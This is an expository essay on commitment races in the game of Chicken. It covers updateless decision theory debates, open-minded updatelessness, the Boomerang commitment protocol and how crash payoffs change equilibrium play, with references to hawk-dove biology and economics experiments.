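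Before reading the other program in Chicken, an updateless agent considers whether a policy of yielding would encourage others to stand firm. If so, it may decide not to yield even when it later faces a firm program. Some people therefore expect advanced AI systems to avoid commitment races by being updateless.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued against this hope. If an agent lets its action depend on the other's, it can always avoid a crash, but the other can take advantage of it. If it doesn't, it keeps its influence but can't correct a mistake. Soto thinks an agent faces this choice with every piece of information, including conclusions it reaches just by thinking, because working out what the other agent might do is a rough simulation of that agent.

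An agent that learns everything before deciding which information to use can still be influenced by others through that information if its decision depends on what it has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on that, the agent has decided in advance. Abram Demski, who had worked on the problem with Soto, described a meeting between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

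#### Does knowing about a commitment do any harm?

Yudkowsky objected to this picture of an agent that fears information. He argued that for an updateless agent, learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Such an agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone goes out of their way to punish it for knowing something, and the punisher would lose something by doing so.

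Reading its opponent's code seems to harm a program only if the program is written to swerve in response to what it reads. A program that reads all the code and then goes straight does exactly what a program that never reads it does.

Soto accepted the correction and said the argument didn't depend on the fear. The argument was that an agent must decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns, and the best decision depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. Agents with different priors can choose policies that clash, for instance because each expects the others to accept a different idea of fairness.

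Two updateless players may crash even if they share a prior. Suppose they are choosing between the firm program and the responder, and each thinks that 60% of others submit responders and the rest firm programs. The expected share of firm opponents, 40%, is below the threshold of one half, so both players stand firm and crash. They crash because each decided in advance to stand firm whatever the other had committed to, not because either learned of the other's commitment. If one of them had expected only 40% responders, it would have submitted a responder, and they would not have crashed.

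Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to avoid this problem. Soto doubts that intelligence helps as much here as elsewhere, because the other agents become more intelligent too. A Go player that improves can beat people more easily, but not a copy of itself. Clever agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same approach and coordinate easily. Agents that stake everything on their prior beliefs may also be less likely to last, much as gamblers who maximise their average winnings tend to go broke sooner than those who bet cautiously. But agents that always adapt may lose their resources to bullies.

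A commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes, so it would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto answered that calculation and observation are hard to separate, and that others might not give up the advantage of exploiting what such an agent works out. The two are hard to separate in the program game, for example, because a program observes the other's text but has to calculate what that text will do.

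### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent can take its time over a commitment as long as it finishes before it simulates the other agent. The only other deadline is the point at which it has thought for so long that others can no longer feasibly work out what it has decided. Every sensible agent knows that the other will also commit before looking, so it should choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other's.

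The post illustrates this with two agents dividing a pie. Each commits to a share and to a graded punishment if the other takes too much. If both ask for 49%, there is no conflict. If both ask for 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers further punishment, but the amounts get smaller and smaller, and each side ends up with 47%.

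More generally, if both ask for 50 + d percent, each gets 50 − 3d percent. They lose little if their demands overlap slightly, and both get nothing once they ask for about 67%. The demands of two firm programs can't overlap by a small amount, so programs in Chicken could copy the scheme only by making demands that come in degrees, such as how often each should win.

Within days, the post's author became less confident, and then found what might be a fatal flaw. The first worry was that an agent thinking about its commitment might happen to imagine the other agent accurately, and so be open to influence before it had committed. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar precaution, postponing thought about hostile agents until one knows more about bargaining, but it faces the same difficulty.

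The flaw was that an agent that refuses ultimatums would sensibly make an exception for opponents who became rigid without knowing it would do so. Yielding to those opponents avoids crashes and, on the post's assumptions, doesn't encourage anyone to become rigid. But opponents would then benefit again from becoming rigid in ignorance of the exception. This agent is a more careful version of the exception program. The author now claims only that graded punishments can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

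A commenter argued that refusing a rigid opponent punishes the earlier decision to become rigid. The author came to think this might be a better defence, if even a simple agent can foresee enough of a complicated agent's reasoning for the refusal to influence the simple agent's decision.

### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

If agents do commit too early, allowing them to correct commitments based on an incomplete view of the situation might help. Macé and colleagues studied agents that have never thought of a possibility, rather than merely misjudged it. They propose open-minded updatelessness as a way for these agents to respond when the possibility does occur to them.

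In their example, Alice again plays against the predictor. She gets 0 if she wins, −1 if she yields alone and −10 in a crash. She knows only of the normal predictor, which responds to her policy, so she adopts the policy of always going straight. Then she sees the predictor go straight, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that there might be a "crazy" type that goes straight whatever her policy is.

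A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the crazy type at the start, had it thought of it, and switches to the policy that would then have been best. She doesn't treat the move she has just seen as evidence about which type she faces. If p is the probability she settles on, always going straight averages −10p and yielding gives −1, so she swerves when p is above one tenth. (With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold would be two thirds, because a crash costs less compared with winning.)

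| Alice's approach | Against the normal predictor | Against the crazy type | Average if p is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The table's second column shows the objection: the normal predictor would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice, but when it foresees that going straight will make Alice think of the crazy type and yield, it goes straight and wins. Macé and colleagues showed that no policy can always be both the best by the agent's improved prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prioritize the first, and accept that Alice will sometimes lose to a bluff.

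Kokotajlo objected that the race then continues by other means, since a bully can threaten an open-minded agent, wait for its awareness to grow and watch it give in. The reply was that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. That is some comfort, because Alice would have chosen to yield if she had known of both types all along. It doesn't take away the bully's reward. Another critic distrusted the idea of reconstructing a prior one never had, and Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose it. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, has since argued for the approach. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

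### Giving commitments time to lapse

Boomerang, a protocol proposed in 2023, takes a more practical approach. Agents publish their commitments on a shared register, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. There are three basic rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
- Before the delay ends, its owner submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke it, and opens the seal afterwards. Anyone who finds out the decision early may cancel the commitment, which discourages owners from revealing it.
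- A decision may depend on somebody else's only if the other commitment becomes binding earlier.

Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob throws out his a second later, before noticing that she has. Under ordinary rules they crash. Now suppose that both wheels come back after a one-minute delay, and each player can keep or revoke the commitment. Only Bob can make his decision depend on the other player's, so he submits "if Alice keeps her commitment, I revoke mine". Alice then has every reason to keep hers, so she goes straight and Bob swerves.

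A fourth rule allows bargaining by letting Alice revoke her commitment on condition that Bob keeps to an offer he makes during the delay. In the example, winning is worth 10, yielding −20 and a crash −100. Bob proposes that both stop, that he publicly call Alice the braver driver and that he pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

Under the protocol, the first player's commitment becomes binding before the second player's, so the first player keeps the advantage. This addresses the objection of a critic who thought that anyone expecting to be first would prefer an irrevocable commitment. A harder problem is getting everyone to use the register. Agents could bind themselves elsewhere, or pay a trusted go-between to make a supposedly secret decision credible. A second player might also refuse to back down to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

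The protocol still aims to leave a single race at the very beginning, after which speed shouldn't matter. Two programs submitted together have no timestamps to compare, so their owners would need another tie-break, such as a shared coin flip. A register records clock time, but publishing first may not stop Alice from yielding. If Bob can convince her in advance that he would never revoke, she may give up her own commitment. Boomerang can prevent a crash caused by slow messages, but not one caused by each side expecting the other to give way.

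### What evidence would settle the dispute

If Kokotajlo is right, agents will sometimes avoid learning about each other. An experiment could ask capable AI systems to write programs for Chicken and offer each one the other's design notes before it submits. In half the games, each designer would know that the other had been offered its notes. If designers refused the notes, or rushed to submit a program that always stands firm, mainly in those games, that would be good evidence of a race to commit first. If they read the notes and did no worse for it, that would favour Yudkowsky's view.

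It would also help to measure how the crash rate changes as the programs' designers become more capable. Yudkowsky's view implies that crashes should nearly disappear, while Soto's allows them to continue however capable both sides become. The designers should come from different developers, because copies of one model may share a prior and an idea of fairness. Some games should be asymmetric, so that different ideas of fairness lead to different demands.

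Theory could settle part of the question. Wei Dai complains that nobody has a general decision rule that discourages early commitments without relying on particular beliefs about other agents. Finding such a rule would answer that complaint, and proving that none exists would support Soto. The conflict that Macé and colleagues found is a small step towards such a proof, but it concerns only agents whose awareness grows. Neither the rule nor the proof would show which beliefs real agents start with, and in Chicken two agents that both follow their rule correctly can still crash, depending on those beliefs.

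## How the payoffs change the result

The harm done by a wrong belief about the other program depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a crash is only one point worse than yielding, which is a small difference for a head-on collision. Suppose T, R and S stay at 3, 2 and 1, but the payoff for a crash is −9 or −99.

### A worse crash

The next table applies the formula for p*, the probability of going straight in the mixed equilibrium, to each version.

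| Crash payoff | p* | Meetings that crash | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 in 4 | 1.50 |
| −9 | 1/11 | 1 in 121 | 1.91 |
| −99 | 1/101 | 1 in 10,201 | 1.99 |

In equilibrium, making the crash worse leaves both players better off. When the crash payoff drops from 0 to −99, each player goes straight about 50 times less often. A crash happens only when both go straight, so crashes become about 2,550 times rarer, which more than makes up for the extra damage each one does.

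In *Game of Chicken*, Wiens gets a similar result for the race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two drivers head for a cliff and the first to jump out is the chicken. With payoffs of 10, 5, −10 and −1,000, each driver tries to jump last only one time in 199. Each averages 4.92, close to the 5 they would get by always jumping together.

A severe crash also rules out the worst equilibria of the program game, in which two programs recognise each other and still sometimes crash. Each player must still average at least the security payoff. As *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) notes, this is what a player gets by backing down, so it stays at 1 however bad the crash is. If both programs go straight with the same probability, they can crash in up to half of their meetings when the crash payoff is 0, but in at most one in 11 when it is −9 and one in 101 when it is −99.

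### What a wrong guess costs

All this assumes that players stand firm exactly as rarely as they would in equilibrium. Suppose instead that, regardless of the payoff from a crash, 5% of the other programs are firm and the rest are responders.

| Crash payoff | Firm program's average | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.85 | 1.95 |
| −9 | 2.40 | 1.95 |
| −99 | −2.10 | 1.95 |

An owner who knew that 5% of programs are firm would stand firm in the first two games and submit a responder in the third. An owner who thought that only one program in 200 is firm would stand firm in the third game too, expecting to average 2.49 rather than about 2 with a responder. The owner would actually average −2.10, which is 4.05 points per game less than the responder would get, because the estimate was wrong by four and a half percentage points.

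More generally, if the true chance of a firm opponent is q and q is above p*, standing firm costs

(q − p*)(T − R + S − P)

compared with submitting a responder. The second bracket is 2, 11 or 101 in the three games, so each percentage point above the threshold costs 0.02, 0.11 or 1.01. The opposite mistake, yielding when standing firm would have been better, never costs more than T − R, which is 1 in all three.

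An owner who is unsure about q needs only its average, because the expected payoffs are linear in q, but that average has to include the chance that the owner is badly wrong. For example, an owner who is 98% sure that nobody stands firm, and thinks there is a 2% chance that everybody does, should use a q of 2%, which is enough to make yielding better when the payoff from a crash is −99.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, players crash because each is too confident that the other will play in their favour. The worse the crash, the more confident a player must be to stand firm. A player who is certain that the other program is either the exception program or the firm program should stand firm only when the chance of the exception program is above one third, five sixths or 98%, depending on how bad the crash is. Fewer pairs of players will be that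 confident when the crash is worse, but a pair that is will still crash, and in the game with the worst crash they get −99 each.

The mixed equilibrium is also easy to upset, because a player who switches to always going straight loses nothing as long as the other keeps to the equilibrium. If the payoff for a crash is −99, the player who keeps to it averages 2.01 against someone who always swerves but 0.01 against someone who always goes straight. Wiens points out that either player can hurt the other this way, and that if both try it, they crash.

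#### Do people adjust to the payoffs?

With practice, people can get close to the mixed equilibrium. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play hawk–dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time, earning money as they played. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to this equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations that played against each other, they moved towards a very unequal outcome, with one population aggressive and the other giving way.

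These players could see how they were doing and adjust, but someone who submits a single program can't. Where one meeting in 10,000 ends in a crash, few people would ever see the crashes that are supposed to keep them cautious.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't respond much to how bad a clash is. Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq (2023), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, gave players eleven actions, from full hawk to full dove. A full hawk got 76 against a full dove, who got 24, and two full doves got 50 each. Two full hawks got 5 each in one version and 15 each in another. If only the two extreme actions had been available, raising the clash payoff from 5 to 15 would have raised the equilibrium share of hawks from 58% to 74%. Blázquez de Paz and colleagues found no difference between the two versions in efficiency or individual behavior. But the payoff change was small, and it reduced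 the number of equilibria from six to two, so this is weak evidence about a crash that is a hundred times worse.

### Refusing when a crash is severe

A player who refuses to reward commitment goes straight against a firm program just often enough to limit that program's owner to a fair payoff, F. The results below are for F = 2. The last two columns give the largest share of unconditionally firm opponents at which refusing still beats always yielding, assuming as before that all other opponents foresee the player's policy.

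| Crash payoff | Refusal probability | Cost to the refuser per firm opponent | Refusing with this probability pays below | Always refusing pays below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 75% | 50% |
| −9 | 1/12 | 0.83 | 55% | 9% |
| −99 | 1/102 | 0.98 | 50% | 1% |

The refuser crashes less often as the crash gets worse, but pays more on average for refusing. The cost is

(T − F)(S − P) / (T − P),

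which rises towards T − F as P falls. Refusal takes one point from the firm program's owner in all three games, but when a crash pays −99 it costs the refuser almost as much. The refuser is then left with about 0.02 against each firm program, where yielding would have given 1.

Even so, refusing with the right probability remains worthwhile when up to half of all opponents are firm, whereas refusing every time becomes a very bad policy. FairBot, PrudentBot and the matching program therefore do badly, because they always go straight against a firm program. When two versions of the matching program meet, the probability that their texts are identical must be above 1/2, 10/11 or 100/101, depending on the payoffs. It is hard to see how two people who hadn't agreed on a text could be 99% sure of having written the same one.

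The right refusal probability also depends on the payoffs. If a crash were worth −99, a program that still went straight one time in three would average about −32 against firm opponents.

Severe crashes make refusal a stronger deterrent. If some players refuse every time and the rest submit responders, the share of refusers needed to make standing firm unprofitable falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 102. Making the crash milder would reverse this effect. In the population of firm programs and responders, raising each player's crash payoff from −99 to 1 would eventually lower the average payoff from 1.99 to 1.

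### Where Chicken turns into another game

Only the ratio of T − R to S − P matters for p*, so changing the prize or the payoff for yielding can do as much as changing the crash. Raising the prize has the opposite effect to worsening the crash:

| Payoff for winning | p* | Meetings that crash | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 1.50 |
| 11 | 90% | 81% | 1.10 |
| 101 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |

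R, S and P are fixed here at 2, 1 and 0. Raising the prize, T, makes both players go straight so often that each ends up with less. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes that, in the mixed equilibrium, the probability that both go straight approaches 1 as T grows without limit. The paper proposes co-action, in which each player chooses the probability that would be best if both used it. With a very large prize, each then goes straight about half the time and averages about a quarter of T. When T is 101, each averages about 26 points, compared with 1.01 in the mixed equilibrium. A shared coin that picked the winner would give each an average of 51.

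If T falls towards R instead, the temptation to go straight shrinks. At T = 2.1, players go straight only one time in 11. At T = 2, neither can gain by going straight when the other swerves, so both swerving is an equilibrium even without programs.

Lowering S has a different effect from lowering P. If yielding alone earns 0.1 points instead of 1, the crash is no worse than before, but p* rises to 91% and 83% of meetings end in a crash. Standing firm is nearly dominant because yielding is only slightly better than crashing. For the same reason, refusal loses only about 0.03 points per firm opponent. Once S is below P, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no program has a reason to yield to a firm one.

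CORE Econ's *The conflict game*, a classroom experiment, shows these borders neatly. Two doves always get 1,000 each and two hawks 250 each, while the instructor changes T and S:

| | T below 1,000 | T above 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S above 250 | Swerving is always better | Chicken |
| S below 250 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |

In a stag hunt, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer swerving together. A player therefore does better to commit to swerving, since a program that always goes straight would only lead the other player to go straight too.

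People seem to behave differently depending on whether the payoffs make a game Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites earlier work in which people cooperated significantly more in repeated Chicken than in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same average payoff across outcomes.

#### When taking turns is better

The running example lies on another border because R is exactly the average of T and S, so two players who take turns winning do as well as two who always swerve. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* used payoffs with this property in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that a player who exploited the other by mistake could make up for it by being exploited in the next round.

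If R is below that average, both swerving no longer gives the players their highest combined payoff. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* makes this point about Chicken and measures how far the average payoff in the evolutionary equilibrium falls below the best possible average. In the running example, the shortfall is half a point.

Suppose winning pays 5 and the other payoffs stay at 2, 1 and 0. Two matching programs get 2 each, but programs that used a shared coin to take turns would average 3 each. This also changes the fair payoff for the refusal rule. A refuser that uses 3 as the fair payoff goes straight against a firm program 40% of the time, while one that still uses 2 does so 60% of the time and crashes more often than necessary.

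### Checking the results against hawk–dove

Biologists describe the game with only two numbers, the value of the prize (V) and the harm from being injured in a fight (C). A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, two doves get V/2 each on average, and two hawks fight until one is injured, which gives each of them (V − C)/2 on average. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) show in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that the stable probability of fighting is V/C if C is greater than V. Otherwise animals should always fight, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

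The formula for p* gives the same answer:

(V/2) / (V/2 + (C − V)/2) = V/C.

Taking 1 from every payoff in the running example gives a hawk–dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, in which animals choose to fight half the time. Crash payoffs of −9 and −99 correspond to C = 22 and C = 202, which reduce that share to 1/11 and 1/101, as before. In an example from Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, V is 2, C is 10 and the population settles at 20% hawks.

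Maynard Smith and Parker also studied a version in which each animal chooses how far to escalate by setting the greatest risk of injury it will accept. The contest stops when one animal is injured or reaches its limit. The animals accept less risk when injury is more serious, but Maynard Smith and Parker's formula implies that an injury ends V/C of all contests, compared with V²/C² in the game with two actions. When C is 202, that is one contest in 101 instead of one in 10,201.

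The expected harm from these injuries adds up to V, the value of the prize, however serious an injury is, so the animals gain nothing on average from competing. The finding that a worse crash makes equilibrium play better for everyone therefore depends on the players having only two actions, and might not hold for programs that could escalate by degrees.

### When only one player has a lot to lose

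Suppose that player 1 gets 0 from a crash and player 2 gets −99, while both still get 3, 2 and 1 from the other outcomes. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 is the more cautious, even though a crash is worse for player 2. Player 2 goes straight half the time, and player 1 only one time in 101.

This happens because each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent between going straight and swerving. Player 1 must hardly ever go straight, or player 2 would always swerve. Player 2 can go straight half the time, because a crash hurts player 1 so little. Player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 1.99, so player 2 does better even though a crash is far worse for player 2.

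The prediction changes if only one player can commit and the other reads the commitment before choosing. Whichever player commits then wins. Player 2 would get 100 points more by yielding than by crashing, and player 1 only one point more, but even a one-point gain makes yielding the better choice.

If both submit programs at once, player 1 should stand firm when the chance of a firm opponent is below one half, while player 2 should do so only when it is below 1/101. Player 2 can work out that player 1 is much more likely to stand firm, and so has good reason to submit a responder. If two populations each started with 5% firm programs, they would also end up with every player 1 standing firm and every player 2 yielding.

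#### Which prediction fits better

Experiments mostly support the prediction that the player with more to lose gives way. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students play a game in which a thief could take 50 units from each of several victims. Any victim could get everyone's money back by paying a fee, so each preferred that somebody else pay. With two victims, this is Chicken, except that the fee is the same whether or not the other victim also pays.

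When one victim's fee was 25 and the other's was 35, the one with the lower fee had more to lose if neither paid. The mixed equilibrium predicts that this victim pays 30% of the time and the other 50%. Instead, groups tacitly settled on the victim with the lower fee as the one to pay. Przepiorka and Diekmann add that the mixed equilibrium isn't evolutionarily stable when the players are unequal.

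Blázquez de Paz and colleagues also tested a version of their game in which one player was stronger. If the players had only the two extreme actions, yielding to a hawk instead of fighting would leave the stronger player 29 points better off and the weaker one 9. The stronger player would be more aggressive in the mixed equilibrium of that two-action game. But in the experiment the weaker players were more aggressive overall, and players coordinated more often than when both were equally strong.

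One explanation is risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from switching. If player 1 wins, player 1 would lose 1 by switching and player 2 would lose 100, so the product is 100. If player 2 wins, each would lose 1, so the product is 1. Risk dominance therefore selects the equilibrium in which player 2 yields. Cabrales, Garcia-Fontes and Motta (2000) found in a related game that risk dominance predicted behaviour better the more unequal the players were.

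In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues compared several theories with data from two sets of experiments and rejected both risk dominance and the mixed equilibrium. No theory explained all the data, but the best fit was a model in which players make random errors, and are less likely to make errors that would lower their payoff more.

#### Refusal and misjudged stakes

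Refusing to reward commitment, a policy meant to protect players from bullying, is also much harder for the player with more to lose. To hold player 1 to a payoff of 2, player 2 has to go straight against player 1's firm program one time in three, a probability set by player 1's payoffs. Player 2 loses about 33 points per meeting by doing this. Player 1 can hold player 2 to the same payoff by going straight one time in 102, and loses only about 0.01 points per meeting.

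A severe crash can also preserve an odd arrangement once everybody expects it. Maynard Smith and Parker found that when one animal is larger and both know it, there may be two stable conventions. In the "common-sense" one the smaller animal retreats, and in the "paradoxical" one the larger animal does. If the larger animal wins three fights in four, the paradoxical convention can last whenever the harm from injury is more than three times the value of the prize. Nobody fights while it lasts, and a larger animal that challenged it would risk a serious injury. Similarly, if player 1 already knew that player 2 would stand firm, player 1 would do best to yield.

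Either convention can fail when the animals misjudge each other. Two animals will fight if each thinks it is the larger under the common-sense convention, or the smaller under the paradoxical one. Program owners could similarly misjudge who has more to lose. Reading the other program's code would show that it was going to go straight, but not how much its owner would mind a crash.
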